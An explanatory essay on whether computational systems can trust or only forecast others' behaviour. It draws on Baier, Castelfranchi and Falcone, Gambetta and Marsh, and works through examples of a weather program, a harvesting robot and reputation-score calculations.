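# Can computational systems trust, or only forecast what others will do?

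## What is the difference between trusting someone and predicting what they will do?

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another on whom it depends. People trust friends with secrets, surgeons with their bodies and strangers with directions, each time relying on someone they do not control for something they care about. Moral philosophers paid the subject little attention until 1986, when Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, complained of a "strange silence" about it. Much of the work since then has tried to explain what trust involves beyond a well-founded prediction. Computer programs now forecast what people and other programs will do, and some keep a running score of how far to rely on each of them. Whether any such program trusts anyone depends on what trust is.

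Suppose that Ruth and Daniel both need their colleague Martin at a meeting because he has the figures. Martin has come to eighteen of the last twenty meetings, and both would put the chance of his coming at 90%. Both plan their morning around him. Ruth thinks of Martin much as she thinks of the bus she takes to work. Daniel asked Martin to come, believed him when he said he would, and has not thought about it since. Martin stays in bed and misses the meeting. Ruth lowers her estimate a little and looks for the figures elsewhere. Daniel does the same, but he also thinks that Martin has let him down, and he wants to know why. Most people would say that only Daniel trusted Martin, although both gave the same odds and made the same plans.

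A third person, Helen, has no business at the meeting and is guessing the attendance for fun. She also puts the chance that Martin will come at nine in ten. Helen is making a forecast, since she thinks he will probably come but doesn't care whether he does. Ruth relies on Martin, meaning that she acts on the assumption that he will come. Daniel both relies on Martin and trusts him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the debate, takes its account of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. A climber whose only rope is frayed relies on it even if she doubts it will hold. So reliance doesn't require a favourable forecast, and a person can also forecast an event without relying on it, as Helen does.

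### Kant's neighbours

The stock example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, who kept a strict daily timetable in Königsberg. Baier wrote that if his neighbours used his habits as a clock, they might be disappointed should he sleep in one day, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. In later tellings, the townspeople keep time by his daily walk. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, calls the habit "putative", but the argument works even if nobody in Königsberg did this. Kant had promised his neighbours nothing and did not get up for their convenience, so they were relying on a good prediction rather than trusting him.

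Baier's own explanation is that the trusting person relies on the other's good will, whereas the neighbours relied only on habit. She also describes a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. A blackmailer also relies on his victim, and may predict the victim's behaviour very well.

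These cases remove the trust while keeping the prediction equally good. Trust can also decrease as the prediction improves. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen, 2012) describes a client considering whether to hire a dredging company. The client can try to assess the environmental risks of the job, or can judge the company by its reputation and the regulators it answers to, and leave the methods to its engineers. If the client studies the company's entire history and then monitors every stage of the dredging, the forecast improves, but the client trusts the company less, or at least has less need to. Someone who only wants a forecast would welcome the extra information.

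Baier's pair of lectures, *Trust* (1991), gives an extreme case of this, in which a man has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers on every birthday. The flowers will come unless the bank collapses. Anyone who said she therefore trusted him to remember would be speaking ironically or sourly. On Baier's view, trusting someone means giving them some discretion over how to look after one's interests, and a standing order leaves him no discretion.

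People may also trust someone who they think may well let them down. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, believing that he may well abuse the favour but hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is a weaker example than the flowers, because a sceptic can answer that the parents are only acting as if they trusted him.

### Who trusts whom, with what, and for what

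People rarely trust one another in everything. Daniel may trust Martin to come to meetings but not to keep a secret. Most writers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another to do something or, in Baier's version, trusts another with something valued. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) adds a fourth place for the goal that makes the action desirable. A trustor (Daniel) trusts a trustee (Martin) to perform an action (bringing the figures) that matters to a goal (settling the budget). Chen allows that some trust will not fit this scheme, since a person can trust an old friend without having any particular action in mind.

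What someone is entrusted with determines what counts as failure. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. She may be acting out of good will, but she has acted in an untrustworthy way because the parents entrusted her with the child, not the decoration.

### An attitude, and what people do because of it

Philosophers use "attitude" to mean a state of mind directed at something, such as a belief, desire or emotion. One way to tell these apart is by how they can go wrong. If Martin stays in bed, Daniel's belief that Martin will come is false, and Daniel ought to give it up. His desire that Martin come is unsatisfied rather than false, and he may keep it. Emotions are harder to place. Fear of a dog resembles belief in that it presents the dog as dangerous and is misplaced if the dog is harmless. But fear also involves a feeling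 and an urge to run away, and it can outlast the belief that there is danger, as it does in passengers who know that flying is safe but still grip the armrest.

Where trust belongs among these is one of the main points in dispute. In her 1991 lectures, Baier said that it belongs to all three kinds at once: a belief in the other's good will and competence, a feeling that people notice most when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one, and a willingness to stay within the other's power. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) divides the rival theories into cognitive and non-cognitive accounts. On cognitive accounts, trust is an attitude that one assesses solely or mainly by whether it is true. On non-cognitive accounts, one assesses it mainly on practical grounds, such as what it does for a relationship. This matters for machines because a forecasting program already holds something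 that resembles a belief about what another agent will do, so on a cognitive account it needs comparatively little more in order to trust. If trust is mainly a feeling or a practical stance, better forecasts do not bring a program any closer to it.

Trust, as an attitude, is also distinct from the act of relying. A woman may trust her neighbour with her house keys but never need to hand them over, and a prisoner may eat the food a guard brings without trusting him. Nickel and Vaesen define trust as a disposition to rely *willingly*, which excludes reliance that comes only from coercion or from having no alternative. Philosophers usually contrast trust with "mere reliance", but Nickel (2011) argues in *Trust in Technological Systems* that this compares an attitude with a way of acting. Trust should instead be compared with the judgement that something is reliable, which is very close to a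 forecast.

Kelsall defends an account of trust based on commitment rather than reliance. On either view, an observer who sees one agent hand a task or money to another still has to work out which attitude, if any, lay behind the act.

Trustworthiness differs from both trust and prediction because it is a property of the trustee. A swindler's victims trust him although he doesn't deserve it, and an honest accountant is trustworthy even if nobody trusts him. Baier pointed out that someone can be trusted without knowing it.

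### Betrayal as the mark of trust

Most philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance use some form of a test that looks at what happens when things go wrong. An alarm clock that fails may disappoint its owner but has not betrayed her, while a friend who fails her may have. This test separates Ruth from Daniel, who looked the same before the meeting.

This account has problems, though. The parents who lend the car half expect a dent, and if they get one, "betrayed" seems too strong a word for what they feel. People also trust themselves. Nickel's example is a baker who leaves dough to rise overnight, trusting herself to remember it the next day. If she forgets, the natural response is irritation with herself. Nickel thinks philosophers have focused on betrayal and blame and overlooked the anger and frustration that follow other failures of trust.

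The test can also indicate trust where there was none. A man who never believed that his brother would repay a loan, and planned accordingly, can still feel betrayed when the brother denies having borrowed the money. His sense of betrayal seems to come from what brothers owe each other, regardless of trust.

Even where the test gives the right answer, it doesn't explain what about Daniel's earlier attitude makes it fitting for him to feel let down. The test is also ambiguous in a way that matters little for people but a great deal for machines. If trust requires that the trustor would *feel* betrayed, a program without feelings cannot trust. If it requires only that a charge of betrayal would be appropriate, the program's feelings are irrelevant, and the question is whether anyone can owe it anything.

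### What the missing ingredient might be

There are four strongest proposals for how trust differs from prediction. The first is that the trustor must have a goal that the trustee's action serves, so Helen, who wants nothing from Martin, could not trust him however likely she thought he was to come. The second is that the trustor must judge the trustee to be competent and willing, which is more than judging the outcome to be likely. The third is that trust involves affect, as in Karen Jones's account, which centres on an attitude of optimism about the other's good will. The fourth is that trust involves a normative expectation, so that Helen would expect it *of* Martin that he come, as well as expecting *that* he will. Holton's idea that the trustor takes a "participant stance" towards the trustee is similar. The opposing view is that there is no difference to explain, because trust is just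 a high enough probability that the other will perform, as in the sociologist Diego Gambetta's well-known definition.

The proposals can be combined, as Baier's three-sided account shows, but they can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Viehoff points out that some recent theories define trust as unquestioning reliance. By that definition, the people of Königsberg did trust Kant once they stopped checking his timekeeping against a clock, whatever they thought of his good will.

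Simpson concludes from the long disagreement about trust that it is a mistake to look for a single attitude of trust, because speakers have applied one root notion in many ways and there are several forms of trust. He may well be right about the word. If so, a machine could be capable of trust in one sense but not in another. Anyone who claimed this would still have to explain how the machine's trust, in that sense, differed from its forecasts.

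### Trusting a machine, and a machine that trusts

In *The Elephant in the Room*, a chapter of his book on trust and computing, Stephen Marsh (2021) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The "Frankenstein question" is whether people can trust an artificial intelligence, and the "Prometheus question" is whether an artificial intelligence can trust people. The philosophical literature on machines is mostly about the Frankenstein question. Chen, Nickel and Viehoff all assume that the trustor is a person and ask what can be the trustee.

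Whether something can trust and whether it can be trusted are separate questions, because trusting and being trusted have different requirements. An infant trusts its mother long before anyone could trust the infant with anything, and a locksmith who suspects everybody may have customers who trust him completely. Nickel argues that people can trust artifacts. In his example, someone saves a document in the evening and takes herself to be entitled to find it there in the morning. The word processor needs no attitude for her to trust it. Jones holds that one can trust only things that have wills. That may rule out trusting a thermostat, but it does not stop a thermostat from trusting its owner, who has a will. The thermostat cannot trust because it lacks something a trustor needs, which Jones's condition does not cover.

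If machines have no beliefs, aims or commitments, they do not qualify as trustees on the standard accounts, which require good will or a sense of obligation, or as trustors on nearly any account that distinguishes trust from forecasting. The two conclusions still need separate arguments, because a trustee must be able to care or to have obligations, while a trustor must have something at stake and take some attitude toward whoever could damage it.

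Marsh designed a model with which artificial agents could reason about when, how and for what they trusted one another. He writes that such an agent, given the right signals, "will behave as if it trusts" and will adjust that trust with experience. He leaves open whether a machine can trust a human.

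## Why would a computer that forecasts the weather not be trusting anything?

A weather program uses readings of pressure, wind and humidity to calculate a 70% chance that tomorrow will be dry. Its forecast may be more accurate than any person's. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, argues that such a program has forecasts but no expectations, which on his theory of trust means it trusts nothing. He gave the analysis in *Mind as an Anticipatory Device* (2005) and restated it in *For a 'Cognitive Anatomy' of Human Emotions* (2011).

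Castelfranchi defines a forecast as a belief that a future event is probable, and a hypothesis as a belief that it is only possible. By this definition, a weather program that gives rain a 30% chance forecasts a dry day, not rain.

An expectation is a forecast combined with goals. Someone who expects an event wants to know whether it will happen, so she waits and watches or checks. Usually she also wants it to happen, or wants it not to. Castelfranchi calls expectation "a suspended state after the formulation of a prediction". A farmer who has cut his hay and heard the forecast stays in that state until the next evening, whereas the program is finished once it reports the figure.

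### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A forecast is a belief that some future event is probable.
2. An expectation is a forecast together with the goal of knowing whether the event happens and, usually, a goal that it should or should not happen.
3. A computer that only forecasts the weather has neither goal. An agent that expects something is, in Castelfranchi's words, "concerned and not indifferent", and the computer is indifferent.
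4. So the computer has forecasts about the weather but no expectations.
5. To trust that something will happen is to have a positive expectation of it, which means forecasting the event and also wanting it.
6. So the computer does not trust that tomorrow will be dry, and for the same reason it does not trust anything else.

Step 5 comes from Castelfranchi's work with Rino Falcone. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they describe trust that something will happen as a positive expectation, meaning a belief that agrees with a desire. They also argue that one agent trusts another only in relation to a goal. An agent without goals "cannot really decide, nor care about something", so it cannot trust. The weather program has neither desires nor goals, so it cannot trust in either sense. Castelfranchi makes the same connection in *Why We Need a Non-reductionist Approach to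 Trust* (2006), where he lists prediction among the things trust can be, then immediately corrects the word to "expectation".

On this argument, the forecasting computer trusts nothing even if its output is a belief, or at least functions as one, and however accurate that output is. Someone who denied that programs have beliefs would reach this conclusion more quickly, but would then have to say that no program trusts anything.

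Step 1 only defines a word, and steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject step 2, 3 or 5. Step 3 is hard to dispute for a program that only prints a number, but many forecasting programs do more.

### Two senses of "expect"

In everyday speech, it is fine to say that the computer expects rain, and people who say so don't think it cares whether it rains. Statisticians even call a probability-weighted average an "expected value", whether or not anyone is waiting for it. Castelfranchi does not claim that these uses are mistakes, but he wants a term with a narrower meaning.

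MindRACES's *Research Themes*, a 2006 web page from a project on anticipation in which Castelfranchi's institute was a partner, notes that "expectation" can mean a hope or fear, a forecast, or both. Castelfranchi reserves the word for cases that involve both a forecast and a concern. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2002), in *The mind and the future*, had earlier used "hope-casts", which is clumsy but harder to misread. A computer that forecasts the weather therefore has expectations in the everyday sense but not in Castelfranchi's.

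The strict sense also differs from the normative sense, in which a teacher expects pupils to hand in their homework. The strict sense requires a goal, but not a demand on anyone. A farmer may badly want tomorrow to be dry without thinking the weather ought to oblige. However, Miceli and Castelfranchi report that people whose hope-casts fail can feel a sense of injustice as well as loss, so the two kinds of expectation may be hard to separate in practice.

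### Four kinds of expectation

Castelfranchi classifies expectations by comparing what an agent forecasts with what it wants. In his notation, Bel(x, p) means that agent x believes p, Goal(x, p) means that x has the goal that p, and ¬ means "not". In the table, p is "tomorrow will be dry". The formulas leave out his time indices, which place the belief before the event.

| Kind of expectation | Belief and goal | Example |
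|---|---|---|
| Positive | Bel(x, p) & Goal(x, p) | A farmer with cut hay forecasts a dry day and wants one |
| Negative | Bel(x, p) & Goal(x, ¬p) | A gardener with parched beds forecasts a dry day and wants rain |
| Neutral | Bel(x, p) & ¬Goal(x, p) & ¬Goal(x, ¬p) | A hobbyist forecasts a dry day and only wants to see whether she is right |
| Ambivalent | Bel(x, p) & Goal(x, p) & Goal(x, ¬p) | A farmer with both hay and seedlings wants a dry day and also wants rain |

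Each kind of expectation has a counterpart for an agent who forecasts rain. For example, if the gardener forecasts rain and wants it, her expectation is positive.

A neutral expectation lies between a bare forecast and the other kinds of expectation. When Helen guessed for fun whether Martin would come to the meeting, she had only a forecast. If she looks into the room to check her guess, she has a neutral expectation, because she now wants to know the answer but still doesn't care what it is. Castelfranchi allows that curiosity alone can keep someone waiting to find out.

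This causes a difficulty for his argument. The formula for a neutral expectation contains a belief and no goal about the event, which exactly describes the weather program. His general definition excludes the program, because it says that anyone who expects p also has the goal, from the time of the prediction until after the event, of knowing whether p or ¬p. He also denies that computers have expectations because they have no "interests, desires, needs, objectives". But the hobbyist has no interest in whether tomorrow is dry either, and he counts her as expecting. Step 4 therefore depends entirely on whether the computer has the goal of knowing.

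Trust requires a positive expectation, so a computer that forecasts the weather but has no goal involving it would not be trusting anything, even if it were as curious about the weather as a hobbyist.

### Surprise, disappointment and relief

A forecast and an expectation can contain the same number, and they may be hard to tell apart before the event. The difference is more obvious once the outcome is known. Castelfranchi derives several emotions, or at least their structure, from what the agent believed, what the agent wanted and what happened.

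| Before the event | p happens | p does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bel(x, p) & Goal(x, p) | No surprise; the agent gets what it wanted | Surprise and frustration, which make disappointment |
| Bel(x, p) & Goal(x, ¬p) | No surprise; frustration | Surprise without frustration, which makes relief |

Surprise depends only on the belief. The farmer and the gardener both forecast a dry day, so rain surprises them both, and the more certain they were, the more it surprises them. Their goals explain why one is disappointed and the other relieved. A program with a false forecast and no goals could at most be surprised. Computer scientists have built programs that detect and respond to surprising events, and the survey *Artificial Surprise* compares two such models with a model of surprise in people.

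According to Castelfranchi, disappointment is worse than simply not getting what one wanted. The disappointed person has also made a wrong prediction, which disorients her and may shake her confidence in her judgement. Because she had been counting on the good outcome, missing it also feels like losing something she already had.

The size of the disappointment depends on how certain the belief was and how much the goal mattered. Castelfranchi treats these as largely independent and suggests multiplying them as a first approximation. Suppose the farmer values dry hay at 8 out of 10 and is 70% sure of a dry day. If it rains, his disappointment is 0.7 × 8, or 5.6. If he had been 90% sure, it would be 7.2. A dry day has zero value to the weather program, so the product is zero whether the forecast was 70% or 99%. If the two quantities are independent, better forecasting will never make a dry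 day matter to the program.

Hope, like trust, combines a goal with a forecast, but in hope the goal is important and the forecast is weak or uncertain. Castelfranchi adds in a note that believing the event is possible may be enough. On this account, the parents who lend their teenager the car while half expecting a dent would be hoping rather than trusting. Fear is an expectation of something unwanted, at any degree of certainty. Hope and fear tend to occur together, because a 70% belief in a dry day implies a 30% belief in a wet one. The farmer worries about that 30% as soon as he thinks about it, whereas the program only calculates it by subtracting 70 from 100.

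Emiliano Lorini later refined the analysis in *The Cognitive Anatomy and Functions of Expectations Revisited*. He treats the strength of the belief and the value of the goal as separate formal components, and uses them to analyse how intense a hope or fear is. This makes that part of the theory more precise and easier to program. If the intensity of hope is a function of these two quantities, a machine that has both can compute it.

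### From a forecaster to a harvesting robot

Suppose a farm buys a robot to harvest its wheat. The robot represents dry grain in the store as its goal and chooses plans that lead to it. It receives the weather program's figure of 70% and starts cutting. While the grain lies in the open, the robot measures the moisture and checks the sky every half hour.

The robot has the same forecast as the weather program, but the forecast is relevant to the robot itself. Castelfranchi requires a prediction to be "relevant for the predictor". Thousands of farmers may depend on the weather program's forecasts, but their goals are not the program's goals. The robot's half-hourly checks are an example of what MindRACES calls epistemic control, meaning actions aimed at finding out whether an expected event has happened yet. If one accepts that the robot has a goal at all, it has a positive expectation in the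 strict sense. If it rains on the cut wheat, the robot will have a false belief and an unmet goal, which is the structure of disappointment.

On Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, the robot can therefore trust *that* tomorrow will be dry without trusting *in* anyone. They point out that an agent can trust that something will happen without knowing the cause, and nobody makes a day dry. Philosophers who keep the word "trust" for relations between agents would say that the robot only relies on the weather.

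The last change gives the robot someone to depend on. It can't cover the grain itself, so it arranges for a haulier to bring a cover before nightfall. Based on past deliveries, it estimates a 90% chance that the haulier will come in time. The grain gets wet only if it rains and the haulier fails. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, so the robot's forecast of dry grain rises from 70% to 97%.

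A settled spell of weather could have produced the same 97%, but with the haulier, the robot also depends on another agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two kinds of dependence in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022). An agent depends objectively on another when it lacks the power to reach its goal and the other has that power, whether or not either of them knows this. It depends subjectively when it believes it depends on the other. If the farm manager had booked the haulier without telling the robot, the robot would depend on him objectively but would have no attitude towards him. Once the robot includes his delivery in its own plan, it has delegated part of that plan to him, and Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust the mental counterpart of this kind of delegation.

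The haulier is the first thing in the example that the robot could trust, but it is still doubtful whether it does. So far it has treated him much like the weather, as a source of outcomes with a certain frequency. Castelfranchi and Falcone would also require the robot to have beliefs about the haulier himself, such as that he is able and willing to come. Other writers would require feeling or a normative expectation.

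The same doubt applies to people. Ruth, who needed Martin's figures, had a positive expectation in the strict sense and good reason to be disappointed, yet she did not trust him as Daniel did. Castelfranchi's analysis of expectation explains how Ruth differs from Helen, but not how Daniel differs from Ruth. The robot has reached Ruth's position, while the weather program is in Helen's or a worse one, since Helen might at least become curious.

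### A forecaster that learns from its errors

Step 3 is less secure when the forecaster learns. Suppose the weather program compares its forecast with a rain gauge every evening, then adjusts its settings so that the same input data would have produced a more accurate forecast. Castelfranchi says an expecting agent compares what happens with what it predicted, and this program does that. So it may have the goal of knowing whether the day was dry.

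In *Mind as an Anticipatory Device*, Castelfranchi calls simpler cases like this proto-expectations. His example is the anticipatory classifier, a type of learning program that the computer scientist Martin Butz has worked on. Each of its rules consists of a situation, an action and a predicted result. After acting on a rule, the program compares the prediction with what its sensors register, then strengthens the rule if they match or revises it if they don't. The program uses the prediction to learn, but nothing in the rule represents a goal of finding out the result.

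One way to check whether a system has the goal of knowing is to see what it does when no answer comes. If the rain gauge breaks, the weather program skips that evening's adjustment and produces the next forecast as usual. An agent with the goal of knowing would still try to find out, perhaps by consulting another gauge or asking someone who had been outdoors. By this test, the program has at most a proto-expectation, because it compares its forecast with the data whenever they arrive but does nothing to obtain them.

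An engineer could change this quite easily by adding a routine that looks for missing readings and tries other stations until it finds them. It would then be hard to deny that the program had something like the goal of knowing without a stricter account of goals than Castelfranchi's formulas supply. So steps 3 and 4 are not true of every forecaster. Some forecasting programs could have neutral expectations, but they would still not trust, because a neutral expectation includes no goal that the day be dry.

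A defender of the computer might look for that goal in the way the program learns. The program's adjustments reduce its errors, so in a sense it aims to be right. Having forecast a dry day, it will be right only if the day is dry. It therefore seems to want a dry day, which would make its expectation positive.

The trouble with this reply is that the program gets things right by changing its forecasts, not the weather. It would do just as well by forecasting rain and getting rain. If new readings at midnight point to rain, it drops the dry forecast and loses nothing, but the farmer who hears the same news has lost his hay. A person who has bet on a dry day is more like the farmer, because she can't revise the bet at midnight and wants a dry day so that she wins the money.

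The reply would be stronger for a program that could affect what it predicts. Suppose the forecaster controlled aircraft that can disperse clouds, and sent them up whenever rain threatened on a day it had forecast to be dry. That would be good evidence that it had a goal about the weather, but it would then be doing more than forecasting. Programs that predict what people will do may be closer to this case than programs that predict the weather, since people can hear a prediction and respond to it.

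### Which machines the argument excludes

Castelfranchi concluded that artificial agents with goals can have true expectations, though "unfelt and incomplete" ones, and in 2005 he qualified his claim about computers with the word "currently". By his argument, a computer that forecasts an event without any interest in it is not trusting anything, and neither is a person who does the same.

By "unfelt" he means that such agents lack the bodily side of emotion. He calls his formulas for hope and fear a "cognitive skeleton" and says they are seriously incomplete without the affective and felt component. A complete emotion includes the body's response to a thought and some perception of that response. Ideally, he writes, designers would give artificial agents a real body and the ability to sense its internal state, although this would not be enough without the beliefs and goals. This leaves open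 whether trust also needs the felt part, because step 5 mentions only a belief and a goal.

Researchers have already built programs along these lines. In *Surprise as Shortcut for Anticipation*, Piunti, Castelfranchi and Falcone described an architecture in which expectations and surprise influence how an agent reasons, and tested its effects on the agent's behaviour. In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues put Castelfranchi and Falcone's model of trust into an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They wrote it in Jason, a programming language for such agents, and tried it out on an existing testbed for trust models.

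These programs show that the theory is precise enough to implement. They are weaker evidence that a machine has trusted anyone, because the programmer decides which part of the program to call a goal. The same problem affects the harvesting robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 account, which covers both human and artificial agents, defines an agent's goals as states of the world that the agent "wishes to obtain". An engineer can store a description of dry grain in the robot and make the robot's plans depend on that description. But someone who doubts that the robot trusts the haulier can reply that the robot does not wish for anything.

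## Is trust just a high enough probability that the other will cooperate?

The harvesting robot estimated a 90% chance that the haulier would bring a cover and planned around that figure. In a 1988 essay, Gambetta wrote that when we say we trust someone, we mean that he is likely enough to do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us" for us to consider cooperating with him. If Gambetta is right, the robot may need nothing more to trust the haulier.

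He also gave a more formal definition, which Marsh (1994) quotes in full in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. On this definition, trust is a level of subjective probability, someone's own degree of confidence from 0 to 1, that another agent will perform a particular action. The trustor must form this estimate before he can monitor the action, or without ever being able to monitor it, and the action must affect what he does.

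The definition excludes Helen, who guessed the attendance for fun, because nothing she did depended on whether Martin came to the meeting. It includes both Ruth and Daniel, who planned their morning around him. Since they also gave the same odds, by this definition they trusted him equally. A defender of Gambetta would say that Daniel felt let down because of something other than trust, such as his views about keeping one's word.

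### Why the view is attractive

Trust comes in degrees, as probability does, since people trust some colleagues more than others. It usually follows the evidence, and nobody can simply decide to trust. Gambetta made this point himself: "I cannot will myself to believe that X is my friend." We would expect this if trust is an estimate of what someone will do, because people can't choose their estimates either.

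The view also explains why trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. Nickel and Vaesen describe a woman, Q, who runs a protest group under a repressive government and is deciding whether to invite Ron to join. The group gains a useful member if Ron is loyal, but Q may go to prison if he isn't. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka calls trust "a bet about the future contingent actions of others", and Q can work out whether this bet is a good one. Suppose that inviting Ron is worth 4 to her if he is loyal and −10 if he is disloyal, and that leaving him out is worth 0. If p is the chance that he is loyal, inviting him is worth 4p − 10(1 − p), which is above zero when p is more than 10/14, or about 71%. If the penalty gets harsher and the −10 becomes −96, she needs to be more than 96% sure of him, so the opinion of Ron that justified inviting him before may no longer be high enough.

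Gambetta gives a similar example of a soldier who walks about in a trench in full view of the enemy. The soldier needs an extremely high degree of trust that the enemy will keep to an unspoken truce, because he would lose far more by being wrong than by lying low.

The dredging client, who trusted the company less after investigating it, is more of a problem for this view. The investigation raised the probability of good work, so it should have raised the client's trust. Gambetta's condition about monitoring partly answers this, because a client who watches every stage of the dredging no longer depends on an estimate made in advance. But a client who only reads the company's history is still estimating in advance, with better information.

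Another problem is that a probability can be high enough to act on and still be very low. Gambetta allows that people may have to trust blindly because the alternatives are worse. Suppose Q will lose 9 if she invites nobody, because the police will easily break up such a small group. Inviting Ron is then the better choice if his chance of being loyal is above 1 in 14, or about 7%. Q could invite him while being nearly certain that he would betray her. The psychologist Morton Deutsch called choices like this "trust as despair", but most people would say that Q didn't trust Ron at all. Gambetta could add a minimum probability of, say, 50%, but he would need a reason for choosing that figure, since it would no longer come from what Q stands to gain and lose.

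### How a program calculates trust

If Gambetta is right, many programs already trust, because they estimate how likely another agent is to cooperate and rely on it if the estimate is high enough. Marsh was well into his own work when he found Gambetta's essay, and he thought the similarities were striking. In his model, each agent stores a number for its trust in every other agent it knows. He interprets these numbers as subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, although they range from −1, for complete distrust, to just below +1. He leaves out +1 because it would represent blind trust, which involves no thought about the other agent and so, in his opinion, is not trust.

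An agent in Marsh's model starts with its general trust in the other, which it estimates from their past dealings in similar situations. It then adjusts this for the situation it is in:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the situation matters to it at the moment. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above a threshold:

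cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Marsh's agents also have dispositions. An optimist estimates general trust as the highest trust value it remembers from similar situations, a pessimist as the lowest, and a realist as the average. Suppose three harvesting robots have had the same dealings with the haulier, with trust values of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Each puts utility at 0.8, importance at 0.9, risk at 0.8 and the haulier's competence at 0.6.

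| Robot | General trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Hires the haulier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Realist | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.53 | Yes, but only just |
| Pessimist | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 | No |

Situational trust is not really a probability, since it changes with what the robot stands to gain even if its opinion of the haulier stays the same. The multiplication also produces odd results, several of which Marsh points out. If an agent completely distrusts another (−1) and expects the worst possible outcome (−1) in a situation of full importance, the minus signs cancel and its situational trust is +1.

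In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a score that stays closer to probability. It uses the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the results so far. Before any results, the curve is flat and its average is 0.5. Each success raises the average, and each failure lowers it. After r successes and s failures, the average is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

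Suppose a purchasing program has placed ten orders with a supplier. Eight arrived on time and two were late. The program estimates the probability that the next order will arrive on time as (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. It gains 4 if it relies on the supplier and the order arrives on time, loses 10 if the order is late, and gets 0 if it doesn't order. These are the same stakes that Q faced at first, so the program should order when the probability is above 10/14, or about 0.71. At 0.75, its expected gain is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5, so it places the order.

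If that order is late, the estimate falls to 9/13, or 0.69, and the program stops buying from the supplier. It then learns nothing more from its own dealings, even if the supplier has improved. Gambetta noticed that people who distrust someone also avoid the dealings that might prove them wrong. A reputation system can get around this by also counting other buyers' feedback. One report of a punctual delivery would bring the estimate back to 10/14, and a second would take it above the threshold.

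Deutsch had already proposed a rule like this for people, with an extra term, the security level, which is the margin by which the expected gain must exceed the expected loss. It differs from person to person. A program with a security level of 1 would not have ordered even at a probability of 0.75, because the expected gain exceeded the expected loss by only 0.5.

Computer scientists have not agreed on this definition of trust. Tagliaferri (2019), in *A Logical Language for Computational Trust*, complains that they have produced a "potpourri of definitions". But the purchasing program meets Gambetta's definition if a stored estimate that guides what a program does counts as a subjective probability. The program estimates what another agent will do before it can check, and it acts on that estimate.

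The same code would work for dry days. A farm program might gain 4 by cutting hay on a dry day and lose 10 by cutting it on a wet one. If eight of the last ten days were dry, the program will calculate a 0.75 probability that the next day will be dry, and cut the hay. Yet by Gambetta's definition, the purchasing program trusts the supplier and the farm program trusts nothing, because the weather is not an agent. Marsh avoids this result by allowing trust in inanimate things.

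A defender of Gambetta could reply that "trust" describes what a probability is about, however it is calculated. A bank uses the same software to pay a landlord and a lender, but one payment is rent and the other is a loan repayment. This is a fair reply, but it reduces trust to a forecast about a particular subject. On this view, the farm program would begin to trust as soon as someone replaced its weather records with delivery records, even if it received no indication that the subject had changed.

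### Does the word "trust" add anything?

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that if trust is calculated risk, economists should stop using the word. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote much of his argument in order to answer it. Williamson saw "no obvious value added" in describing a decision to accept a risk as one of trust. A buyer who deals with a supplier has weighed the hazards, the safeguards and the likely benefits, and in his view, once an economist has described these, the word "trust" adds nothing to the explanation. He called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms" and kept the word for special relations between family, friends and lovers.

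Williamson also thought the word "trust" did some harm by making commerce sound friendlier than it is, which gives cynics an advantage over innocents, "since only the innocents are taken in". *The Meanings of Trust*, a later attempt to sort the word's meanings into types, opens with his description of trust as "a term with many meanings".

His argument applies even more clearly to the purchasing program than to human buyers. If the programmer had named the variable that holds 0.75 "trust" and then renamed it "estimated success rate", the program would place the same orders with the same suppliers. With a human buyer, we can at least suspect that something besides the calculation is going on.

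Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that if trust is only subjective probability, the notion is "redundant, useless and even misleading", but they deny that this is all trust is. In their view, risk concerns the outcome of a choice, whereas trust concerns somebody and includes beliefs about that person's abilities, motives and character.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's main example adapts one that Williamson borrowed from sociology, in which a girl lets a young man accompany her and risks being assaulted. They give her an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose son goes to the same school as the young man. Mr Brown would ask his son what the young man is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent. He would not ask for the probability of an assault, and he would have no interest in the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. They argue that a theory containing only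 the final probability cannot explain why some of these facts matter and others don't.

They add that such a theory gives no guidance on how to change the probability. If Mr Brown knows why he is worried, he can talk to the young man or insist on a chaperone. With only a number, he can only hope for the best ("touch wood").

A statistician could answer part of this. Upbringing may be statistically associated with assault in a way that the colour of a car is not, so Mr Brown could simply be looking for the evidence that would most improve his estimate. The point about changing the probability is harder to answer, because to change it he needs to know what causes what. But a mechanic who is worried about a car's brakes also needs to know this, and she doesn't have to trust the brakes in any special sense. So the example shows that a sensible father considers more than a probability, but not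 yet that the rest is trust rather than a well-informed forecast. That depends on whether judging someone to be able and willing differs from knowing the causes of what he will do.

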